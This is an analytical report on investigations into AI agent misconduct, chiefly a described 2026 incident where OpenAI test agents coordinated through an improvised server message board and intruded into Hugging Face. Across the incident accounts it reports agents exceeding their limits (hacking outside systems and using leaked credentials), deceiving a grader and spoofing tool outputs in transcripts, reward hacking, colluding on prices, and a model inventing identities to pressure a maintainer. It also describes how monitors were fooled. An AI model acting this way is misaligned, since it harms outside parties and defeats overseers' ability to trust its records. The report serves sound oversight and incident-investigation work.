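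Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated audit. A few days later, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that the model had fabricated supplier bids, broken truces and ignored refunds while setting a Vending-Bench record. An average over many scenarios can improve while one kind of behaviour stays bad. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in the same simulation and soon undercut it, so the competitive setting probably contributes to the misconduct too.

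Retraining can appear to fix a problem that did not come from training. If a planted policy caused the leak, a model that has learned to withhold customer numbers may ignore the policy. This would stop the leak but leave the policy in the store, and another planted document that asks for patient numbers could still make the model leak them. Developers should therefore test a retrained model with both the original and the clean memory. They should also test it within the original team, since Kutasov and colleagues tested how models behave alone.

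## A diagnosis in practice: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators had unusually full records of what the agents did and wrote, but they ran few of the comparisons that can separate one cause from another.

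### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with its usual cybersecurity filters switched off. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact one another.

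But they could all download software packages from one internal server, which did not keep their activity separate. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed signs of other agents on the server. It created a folder there and used the folder's name to ask for help. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this improvised message board and had posted over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

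Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from using this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the calculated flags would have passed. The agents instead organised large projects to deceive the grader, and many hoped to find information about the grader at Hugging Face.

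On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online, and posted them on the board. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

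### Evidence for each source

A malicious operator is the easiest source to rule out, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions were to attack an assigned program through one specified flaw, and included a warning that any other method would fail the task.

The table lists the main findings about the other sources. It separates findings in which someone changed a condition from those that show only a correlation.

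| Source | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Out-of-bounds probing and serious unsanctioned communication rose during a training run | Correlation |
| Tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved | Correlation |
| Tasks | Agents that could reason for longer joined the board more often | Partly an intervention, since OpenAI set the limits |
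| Channel and memory | Agents that found notes on the server in May began leaving their own | Order of events |
| Channel and memory | Agents rebuilt the board after OpenAI erased it | Unplanned intervention |
| Group | Over 90% of 533 agents already on the board joined the attack | Correlation |
| Safeguards | Production software and instructions cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure by up to 100 times or more | Intervention |

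OpenAI based its training findings on a review of the chains of thought, actions and outputs from millions of past attempts. The overall rate of unsanctioned communication stayed about the same during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that should not have had it, rose sharply. The review also found attempts in which agents were rewarded for breaking the rules. In one, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and passed.

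Training therefore reinforced some of this behaviour, but the rising rates do not show how much of the July attack training explains. An earlier message board was already on the package server while OpenAI was training the research model. Later agents may have had more opportunities to communicate than earlier ones, so part of the rise could be due to a change in their environment. Running checkpoints from different stages of training in one fixed environment would separate the effect of training from that of the environment. OpenAI reports no such test, although it has kept checkpoints of the model in restricted storage.

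OpenAI also believes that the habit of improvising channels came from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful. This is plausible, but testing it would require a comparable model trained without the tool.

If agents discussed 100 tasks on the board, 93 were among the 198 never-solved tasks and seven were among the other 700. That is 47% of the never-solved tasks and 1% of the others, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed.

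The number of never-solved tasks may understate how many are impossible to solve as intended. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, so models must have produced correct answers to at least 70 of them. The estimate may be too high, or agents may have obtained those flags by another route. OpenAI's grader did not check how agents obtained flags.

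Even the 47-fold difference does not show that impossibility itself drove agents to the board. Agents with impossible tasks keep running after others have solved theirs and stopped, so they have longer to find the board. Longer reasoning limits also give agents more time to find it. OpenAI could learn more by repairing the impossible tasks, or by letting agents report a task as impossible without penalty, and then counting how many still looked for a way around the rules.

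The two investigations also differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR had AI agents classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Information about the grader was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. The difference matters because removing solutions from the internet would not remove the motive of an agent that was looking for the grader.

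### The board as a channel and as memory

The agents' use of the server began with small requests. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether another agent could upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and started writing their own. By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to help them reach the internet. The notes influenced later agents much as poisoned memory does, although nobody had planted them as an attack.

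OpenAI then unintentionally ran a version of the clean-memory test. On 6 July it replaced the server, which erased the board. Some of the new agents were exchanging messages less than a day after the first of them began work. The agent that founded the main board on 8 July did not know that others had already started a smaller one, so agents invented the practice at least twice.

The agents therefore did not need the erased notes to rebuild the board. The research model may have learned the habit in training while the first board existed, or impossible tasks and a shared server may together have been enough for agents to reinvent it. Testing a model from before May on the new server with the same tasks would help distinguish between these explanations. The unplanned test was also imperfect because OpenAI changed the access rules when it replaced the server.

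New notes still contributed to the attack once the board existed. Many agents joined after reading other agents' messages, and agents used the board to share credentials and methods for the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. Leaving those files in place made the behaviour easier to continue, whatever had started it.

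The agents wrote to one another in plain but heavily abbreviated language, and anyone who looked at the folder names could have read the messages, so detecting this coordination did not require a test for steganography. Later, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, the agents adopted digital signatures. These let them check who had written a message, which the server itself did not let them do.

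Closing the server would probably have prevented this board, but it might not have ended the coordination, because METR found that agents also exchanged some files through outside services once they could reach the internet.

### What the group contributed

For the finding about 533 agents, METR counted only those that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. They were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and they had already chosen to take part in unsanctioned communication, so the 90% figure does not show how many agents in general would attack a company if they had the chance. Some of the agents that joined the attack may also have done so only briefly.

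The timing suggests that seeing a success mattered. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them showed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server. Participation then rose above 90%. But the agents ran mostly on one model, had similar tasks and received the same new information. Neither investigation gave lone agents the same credentials and method for comparison.

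The agents gave reasons relating both to other agents and to their own tasks. In METR's sample of 100, 21 agents cited helping other agents as a reason, and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. Most also expected the attack to help with their own tasks. Yet one agent recognised that the attack was out of scope and continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

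Better evidence comes from experiments that a lone agent could not have done. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot learn how the grader works by watching what happens next. Some agents near the end of their budgets therefore left automatic scripts that would report to the board after the agents had stopped. Others risked making their own tasks impossible to complete to test ideas for the rest. These plans depended on one agent losing its chance so that others could learn, which means the group did more than make an existing plan more popular.

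The agents also organised their work. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Other coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping the first agent might have slowed the projects to deceive the grader, but there is little reason to think it would have prevented the intrusion.

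Almost no agent acted as a check on the others. METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some remarked that they had no way to report the problem, but did not look for one. Others treated the board as the authority. In one case an agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a private dataset, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. The first agent complied, so the agents could restrain one another, but they rarely did so to stop the hacking.

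### What the safeguards changed

The clearest intervention in the case changed the setup around the model. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often agents compromised out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It compared the light instructions used for research models with the software and system prompt of a commercial product. In preliminary experiments, the commercial product's setup could reduce the tendency to less than 1% of its previous level.

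This is good evidence that the research setup made the misconduct more likely. It is weaker evidence about which part of the setup mattered, because OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together. OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, its coding product, in another. It also does not name the models it tested. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, so the experiments may have used a different one.

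Training could still be a cause of the attack even if safeguards have a large effect, because instructions can suppress a tendency that training created. The result shows what would probably have made the attack less likely, but not why the agents were inclined to attempt it.

OpenAI also used transcripts from the incident to test auto-review, a system in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Because the actions had already taken place, the test does not show how the agents would have responded to being blocked. The agents had spent days looking for ways past one barrier and might have done the same with another. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for the system on ordinary research work.

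### Why each warning looked smaller than it was

OpenAI had several chances to find the problem before 19 July.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the board, and cases of disallowed internet access | OpenAI describes no wider response |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led responders to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
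| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | They rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual account activity on the package server | Responders stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

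OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted what it saw in May. Cheating was common in training, and the company had patched most of the forms it found. The team could easily have seen a few agents passing notes as another case of reward hacking to fix, rather than the start of an organised group.

The alert on 27 June had an even more convenient explanation, because agents in a hacking test are expected to produce traffic that looks like hacking. Responders correctly traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Knowing which test had caused the alert may have made it seem less urgent. A more useful question was whether the agents were attacking their assigned targets. The agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, but responders did not discover this until July.

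After the outage, staff handled the server as a security problem, and did much of that work well. They preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's developer. These steps addressed how the agents had got in, but not why they were trying to. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware at that time of the board's existence and significance. The company's responders in June had seen the board, but the information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

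When Hugging Face announced its intrusion, OpenAI first approached it as a possible victim. Matching the two companies' records connected OpenAI's agents to the intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up OpenAI's server name and the same storage account. The connection would have been harder to make from either company's logs alone.

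OpenAI has since deployed monitoring of its agents' chains of thought, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But the estimate concerns an incident that OpenAI already understood, and an earlier alert might not have been enough to prevent the breach. In June, people investigated an alert from a monitor, and the test continued.

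The delay mattered because the incident grew quickly. The agents first read files from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July, and by early on 12 July they had administrative access to several of its systems. A review that waited for the next working day would have come after most of the attack, whereas the warnings in May and June left weeks to act.

### How far the outside investigation could go

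METR and Redwood had more access than outside investigators usually get, but little time. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The agreed scope covered what the agents did, why they said they did it, how they worked together and whether they concealed it. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The researchers could reconstruct the attack in detail, but they could not rerun it with one component changed because OpenAI had shut down the main model. Their conclusions about motives rest largely on what the agents wrote.

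The researchers checked for missing data, which changed their results. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers traced a random sample of board messages to their authors, they found that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had interacted with the main board.

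With the larger set, the researchers tried to trace another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and identified the likely author of six more. One untraced message in 100 is consistent with up to about 4.7% of messages coming from agents outside the set. This is much stronger evidence that the set is complete than an assurance from the company under investigation, but the sample covered only the main board and does not measure communication elsewhere.

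Two gaps remained in the older evidence. The researchers saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced on 6 July. OpenAI also copied the new board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access and could have altered it. METR considers such tampering unlikely because the agents had little reason to delete messages, and earlier attempts to do so had failed.

A more serious weakness is that AI did most of the reading. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious code change with a misleading label but did not make clear that it was deceptive. METR found no case in which its AI reviewers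 lied, but it is not confident that it would have noticed one. The researchers could have reduced this risk by having another developer's model read some of the transcripts.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. METR states that, apart from cases it notes, the removals did not affect its conclusions. It took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings. The two accounts are only partly independent, since both rely on records that OpenAI supplied.

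### The altered transcripts

The most important disagreement between the accounts is about the records. Agents believed a grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make a rule-breaking solution appear legitimate. They eventually learned to interfere with the software that carried out their tool calls. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another, or receive output the command had never produced.

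METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those it examined. All were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have printed the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the AI reviewers missed several cases that METR knew about from other evidence. An earlier search for deception in the smaller set of transcripts had not found the technique.

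OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This statement and METR's finding could both be true if they refer to different records. Many agents edited log files inside their own environments, and METR agrees that those edits did not affect the transcripts it received. But the false tool outputs did appear in those transcripts. If OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts, its statement is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. If they use records made elsewhere, they may have seen what really happened. OpenAI does not explain which records it means, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

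A third possibility is that OpenAI counts a log as unaffected if it accurately stored what the tool software returned. That accuracy would be of little use to an investigator, since the software could return something false.

The alterations probably did not change the broad account of the attack, because the agents had to take visible steps to prepare them and discussed them openly in their chains of thought. But anyone who saved only commands and outputs would have had no easy way to tell which were genuine. The agents had broken out of their immediate environments into the surrounding virtual machines, so they could have altered even a log kept by the tool software.

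METR found no successful attempt to rewrite earlier parts of a transcript, though it cannot rule one out. The small tests would likely come before any larger deception, but METR looked for intermediate cases and found none. This is reassuring about the period up to 13 July, but less so about 19 July, which METR's investigation did not cover and when agents had much wider access to OpenAI's systems.

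### The UK test of Mythos 5

Later that month, a similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

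Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are not a clean comparison of the models because the runs were not isolated from one another. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed these messages. OpenAI's agents also used text left by other agents.

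Difficult tasks contributed to both incidents. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the misconduct did not depend on the task seeming impossible. The models differed in which limits they crossed. OpenAI's agents vetoed an email to a researcher because they considered it social engineering, while Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a researcher.

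AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so its agents did not need to break out of their environment. Their misconduct began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, when data left through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. This traffic may have been harder to dismiss as part of the test than the network scanning at OpenAI. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Neither organisation caught the behaviour through a monitor designed to watch the agents' actions.

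AISI then ran the model again, which the outside investigators at OpenAI could not do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, but the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

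The reruns make simple misunderstanding a less convincing explanation for Mythos 5's attack. If the model had attacked only because it could not recognise real people, its direct answers should have shown the same confusion. The reruns also show that it is risky to treat a chain of thought as a complete account of motive. METR relied on chains of thought to classify why agents joined the Hugging Face attack, without separate questions like those Järviniemi and colleagues put to Mythos 5.

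AISI (2026) treats containment and the model's behaviour as separate problems. A test environment has to prevent harm no matter how a model behaves, but better containment does not explain why the model ignored the limits of its task.

In other cases, models believed they were in a simulation because the people running the test had told them so. Anthropic found four incidents in which it had told Claude that the simulation had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. To look for more, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging but consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%.

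OpenAI still has the weights of its research model and could run a comparable test on it in a sealed copy of the July environment. Testing the model with and without the board, on both repaired and impossible tasks, would measure how much the group and the tasks each contributed. Testing an earlier checkpoint under the same four conditions would help show what training added.

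## Matching the remedy and the rules to the cause

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI changed its training, test environments, monitoring and rules for responders all at once, without first measuring how much each had contributed. Most companies lack the resources to fix everything, so they need a remedy that addresses the cause they have found and a check that could show if it fails.

| Source | Remedy | Who can apply it | Check that it worked |
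|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Change the reward or the data, and retrain | The developer; a deployer can only switch models or report the fault | Violations fall on tasks kept out of the retraining, in the original team, with both original and clean memory |
| Secret coordination | Close the channel, or record and monitor it | Whoever runs the channel, sometimes an outside service | The joint behaviour stops, ordinary work continues and no new channel appears |
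| Poisoned memory | Remove the entry and its copies, then label new entries with their provenance | Whoever controls the store | The leak stops with the cleaned store, and returns in a test copy that still has the entry |
| Group structure and incentives | Change roles, goals, rewards and permissions | Whoever designed the team, or the people whose instructions conflict | The team breaks rules no more often than one agent doing the whole job |
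| Malicious operator | Close the accounts, warn victims and inform the police | The model's provider or the operator's employer | The same pattern of requests does not return under other accounts |

### What the wrong remedy leaves in place

Ahad and colleagues point out that retraining a model after an attack on its memory leaves the planted document in place. The reverse mistake can last longer. If the model learned to leak information during training, deleting a suspicious policy from memory won't stop the leaks, but staff may keep deleting policies for weeks because a large memory store always contains another one that looks suspicious.

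Closing a channel does not remove the agents' reasons for using it. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched prices through a public board instead, and OpenAI's agents soon rebuilt the message board they had lost.

Reorganising the team does little about a fault that every agent shares. A company might add an agent to check reports for customer numbers, but if that agent runs on the same model, it may have learned the same preference for detail. A simple text search for anything shaped like a customer number does not have this weakness. If an employee ordered the customer extract, changing the agents does not remove that employee's access.

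Choosing a remedy is harder when causes combine. If the leak needed both the original model and the planted document, the company can choose either remedy. Deleting the document takes an afternoon but protects only against that document, while training the model to question unexplained policies takes weeks and may also protect against the next one. If either cause was enough on its own, the company has to keep both remedies in place.

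### What to do while the cause is unknown

Some measures work whatever the source because they act directly on the harm. In the board-report case, a person can read each report before it goes out. The company can also withdraw the agents' permission to read customer numbers, so that they have none to print. Earlier reports in shared memory may also contain the numbers, so the restriction has to cover that memory too.

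Agents that can act on outside systems need isolation as well. The operator can cut their internet access, separate them from shared servers and replace any credentials they have seen. But if the agents have already got past one barrier, stopping them is safer than adding another.

These measures stop the harm but also make its cause harder to find. Once the agents can't see customer numbers, the live system stops leaking them, even if the model and the store are both at fault. The investigator should therefore restrict the live system but keep the original permissions in the isolated copy, using invented customer data.

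Pausing is disruptive, so responders need a rule that does not depend on their confidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, they seem to have let activity continue unless they had a reason to stop it.

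The term "false positive" is the rule's weak point, because responders could have applied it in good faith to the June alert. A better rule would require them to show that the agents were doing only what their instructions allowed.

### What it is worth to test first

Suppose a leak comes from either shared memory or the model, and memory is the cause in 30% of such cases. Rerunning the system with clean memory takes 1 unit of resources, and a wasted retraining takes 100. These numbers are invented.

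A company that retrains immediately wastes 100 in 30% of cases, or 30 on average. In the other 70%, it needed to retrain anyway. A company that runs the test first pays 1 every time and avoids the waste, so it saves 29 on average. In general, the saving is

*p* × *W* − *c*

where *p* is the probability that memory is the cause, *W* the cost of a wasted retraining and *c* the cost of the test. With these costs, the test is worthwhile if memory is to blame in more than 1% of cases.

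The test can still be useful if it recognises only 80% of memory cases, since the average saving is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 − 1, or 23. But if it wrongly identifies memory as the cause, the company pays for a needless clean-up and retrains later than it should have.

Continuing harm usually strengthens the case for testing. Suppose the company leaves the system running, leaks cost 2 a day, retraining takes 20 days and the test takes one. With a perfect test, avoiding useless retraining saves another 12 on average (0.3 × 20 × 2), while delaying necessary retraining by a day costs 1.4 on average (0.7 × 2). The total saving rises from 29 to about 40.

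An easy remedy may be worth applying before the cause is known. If nobody needs a channel, saving its messages and then closing it may take less work than finding out whether the agents misused it.

A diagnosis is also valuable when it identifies the model as the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reviews ten cases of worrying behaviour that had benign explanations. It argues that firm proof of misalignment is especially useful for justifying an expensive response that people may resist. A developer who can blame a customer's documents has little reason to spend 100 on retraining until a rerun has ruled those documents out.

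### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour behind the July attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It also blames missing safeguards in its internal tests and a weak response to early warnings. Its plan has measures for all of these.

In training, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training environments teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions, even when they find exposed credentials or peer agents try to persuade them otherwise.

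Grading the method could backfire if it is the only change. The July agents already believed that a grader would check their method, and they responded by trying to deceive it. If an honest agent with an impossible task still scored zero, a stricter grader might encourage more deception. Rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible removes the pressure to deceive, so it is probably the more important change. It could also teach them to give up on hard tasks, which OpenAI could detect by counting how often agents declare a task impossible that others have solved.

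The plan to teach distrust has a similar drawback. In the simulated chemistry laboratory, general safety warnings made agents refuse many harmless requests, so OpenAI needs to measure whether its agents still cooperate when they should.

OpenAI is isolating its test environments to limit channels, so that a single compromised service does not give access to the internet or other internal networks. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers every workload that involves tools.

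Outside testers have found weaknesses in this kind of monitoring. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system during three weeks of tests. In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, a METR researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read his or her notes and brainstorming. Monitoring a model's reasoning is therefore valuable, as long as that reasoning still reveals the model's plans.

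For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause gave it time to strengthen its defences, but the plan does not specify what result would show that the new alignment training had worked. Because OpenAI introduced the measures together, a year without incidents would not show which of them had helped.

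### METR's proposal for independent investigations

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that companies keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents clearly violated people's intentions, and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

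Investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause.

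METR asks for enough access to answer these questions. Investigators would run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environment, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also wants tests in which the developer retrains a model without part of its data. This could take weeks or months, so investigators could first do a narrower investigation and publish the basic facts.

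METR's visits to OpenAI began the day after it published the proposal, with much less access than the proposal asks for.

The proposal focuses on models' propensities, meaning what they tend to do and why. This suits faults from training and some kinds of coordination. An investigator using it for the board-report leak would also need to ask where each retrieved document came from, although the access METR requests would allow a rerun with clean memory.

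METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. That conclusion is less reassuring for later incidents because the July transcripts contain false tool outputs.

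The list can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the cases, but that may be more because Anthropic is open than because of how its models behave. METR chose the 18 cases from its own tests because they were interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. METR also cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept private.

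The list is even less useful for estimating how common each source is. An agent that follows a planted policy is trying to do what its user's company seems to require, so its case would probably not qualify for the list. A company therefore cannot use the list to estimate *p* in the cost calculation.

### Who can act when agents cross company boundaries

The remedies in the table depend on someone controlling the faulty part. In Gradient Institute's August 2026 report to the Australian government, Reid and colleagues divided deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

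A planted document shows why the tiers matter. If the company owns the store that holds the document, it can delete the document the same day. If a marketplace owns the store, the company has to ask the operator to remove the document, and the marketplace's rules determine how quickly the operator must respond. If the document is on a public website, the company can stop its own agents from reading the site but cannot protect anyone else's. In the UK test, agents followed messages on GitHub, a site the testers likewise did not control.

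The tiers classify agents, however, and the harmful content may come from elsewhere. All three agents in the board-report case belong to one company, so the system falls under singular governance even though an outsider wrote the document that controls it. A company in this tier can still apply the remedy alone, but it should not assume it controls everything its agents read.

Reid and colleagues show policymakers which problems neither individual organisations nor voluntary groups can solve, but do not recommend policies. They discuss single-agent failures only as context and do not examine cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules. Their framework is therefore most useful for channels, shared resources and group incentives. METR's proposal covers much of what the framework leaves out about training, but neither offers much help with a malicious operator.

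### What the law requires for each source

For faults learned in training, the EU's AI Act places the main duties on developers. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must therefore report an incident even before anyone knows its cause. A voluntary code of practice gives them two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm, and calls for a root cause analysis.

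The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 allows it to demand documents. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and seek technical access, including to source code. Article 93 allows it to require risk reduction or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With this access, the Commission could run a suspect model in ways that METR could not. But Article 92 covers the model and does not mention a customer's document store.

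The Act may not cover every internal test. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the main model in the July attack was never meant for release. The exclusion doesn't extend to "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and OpenAI had planned an isolated test. This weakens the argument that the Act applies because the agents attacked real servers. The Commission has a better argument for applying it, which is that the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

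Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as many medical and recruitment tools. A provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A hospital supplier that retrained its model or wiped the model's memory before reporting could break the law and lose the evidence. In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so companies need to check when the rules apply.

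In the United States, developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published their own policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks, according to a list by METR. An outside auditor checking a company against its policy might find that nobody monitors a shared server. But finding out why agents misused the server requires an investigation with access to the models and the logs.

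Poisoned memory that exposes personal data falls under the GDPR, which places most duties on the company that decides how the data are used. Article 33 requires that company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company can send details in stages, so it can notify the regulator before it knows the cause. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 generally requires the company to tell those people too.

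Customer numbers in a board report may violate the GDPR's principle of using no more data than necessary, even if the directors were entitled to see them. Whether this is also a notifiable breach depends on whether a security failure led to unauthorised disclosure. Such a failure is easier to show when the cause is a planted document than when it is a flaw in the model's behaviour. The snapshot of the store also contains personal data, so the company should limit access to the snapshot and record why it needs to be kept.

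Article 15 of the AI Act also addresses attacks on high-risk systems. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned model components and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but not poisoned memory. A policy planted in an agent's memory arguably counts as an input of the last kind, though the agent may retrieve it months after the attacker has gone.

When agents set prices, the cause of high prices can determine whether anyone broke the law. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, and section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". The private messages about minimum prices in Anthropic's game would look like an agreement. It would be much harder to prosecute a case in which prices stayed high because each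 agent watched a public board.

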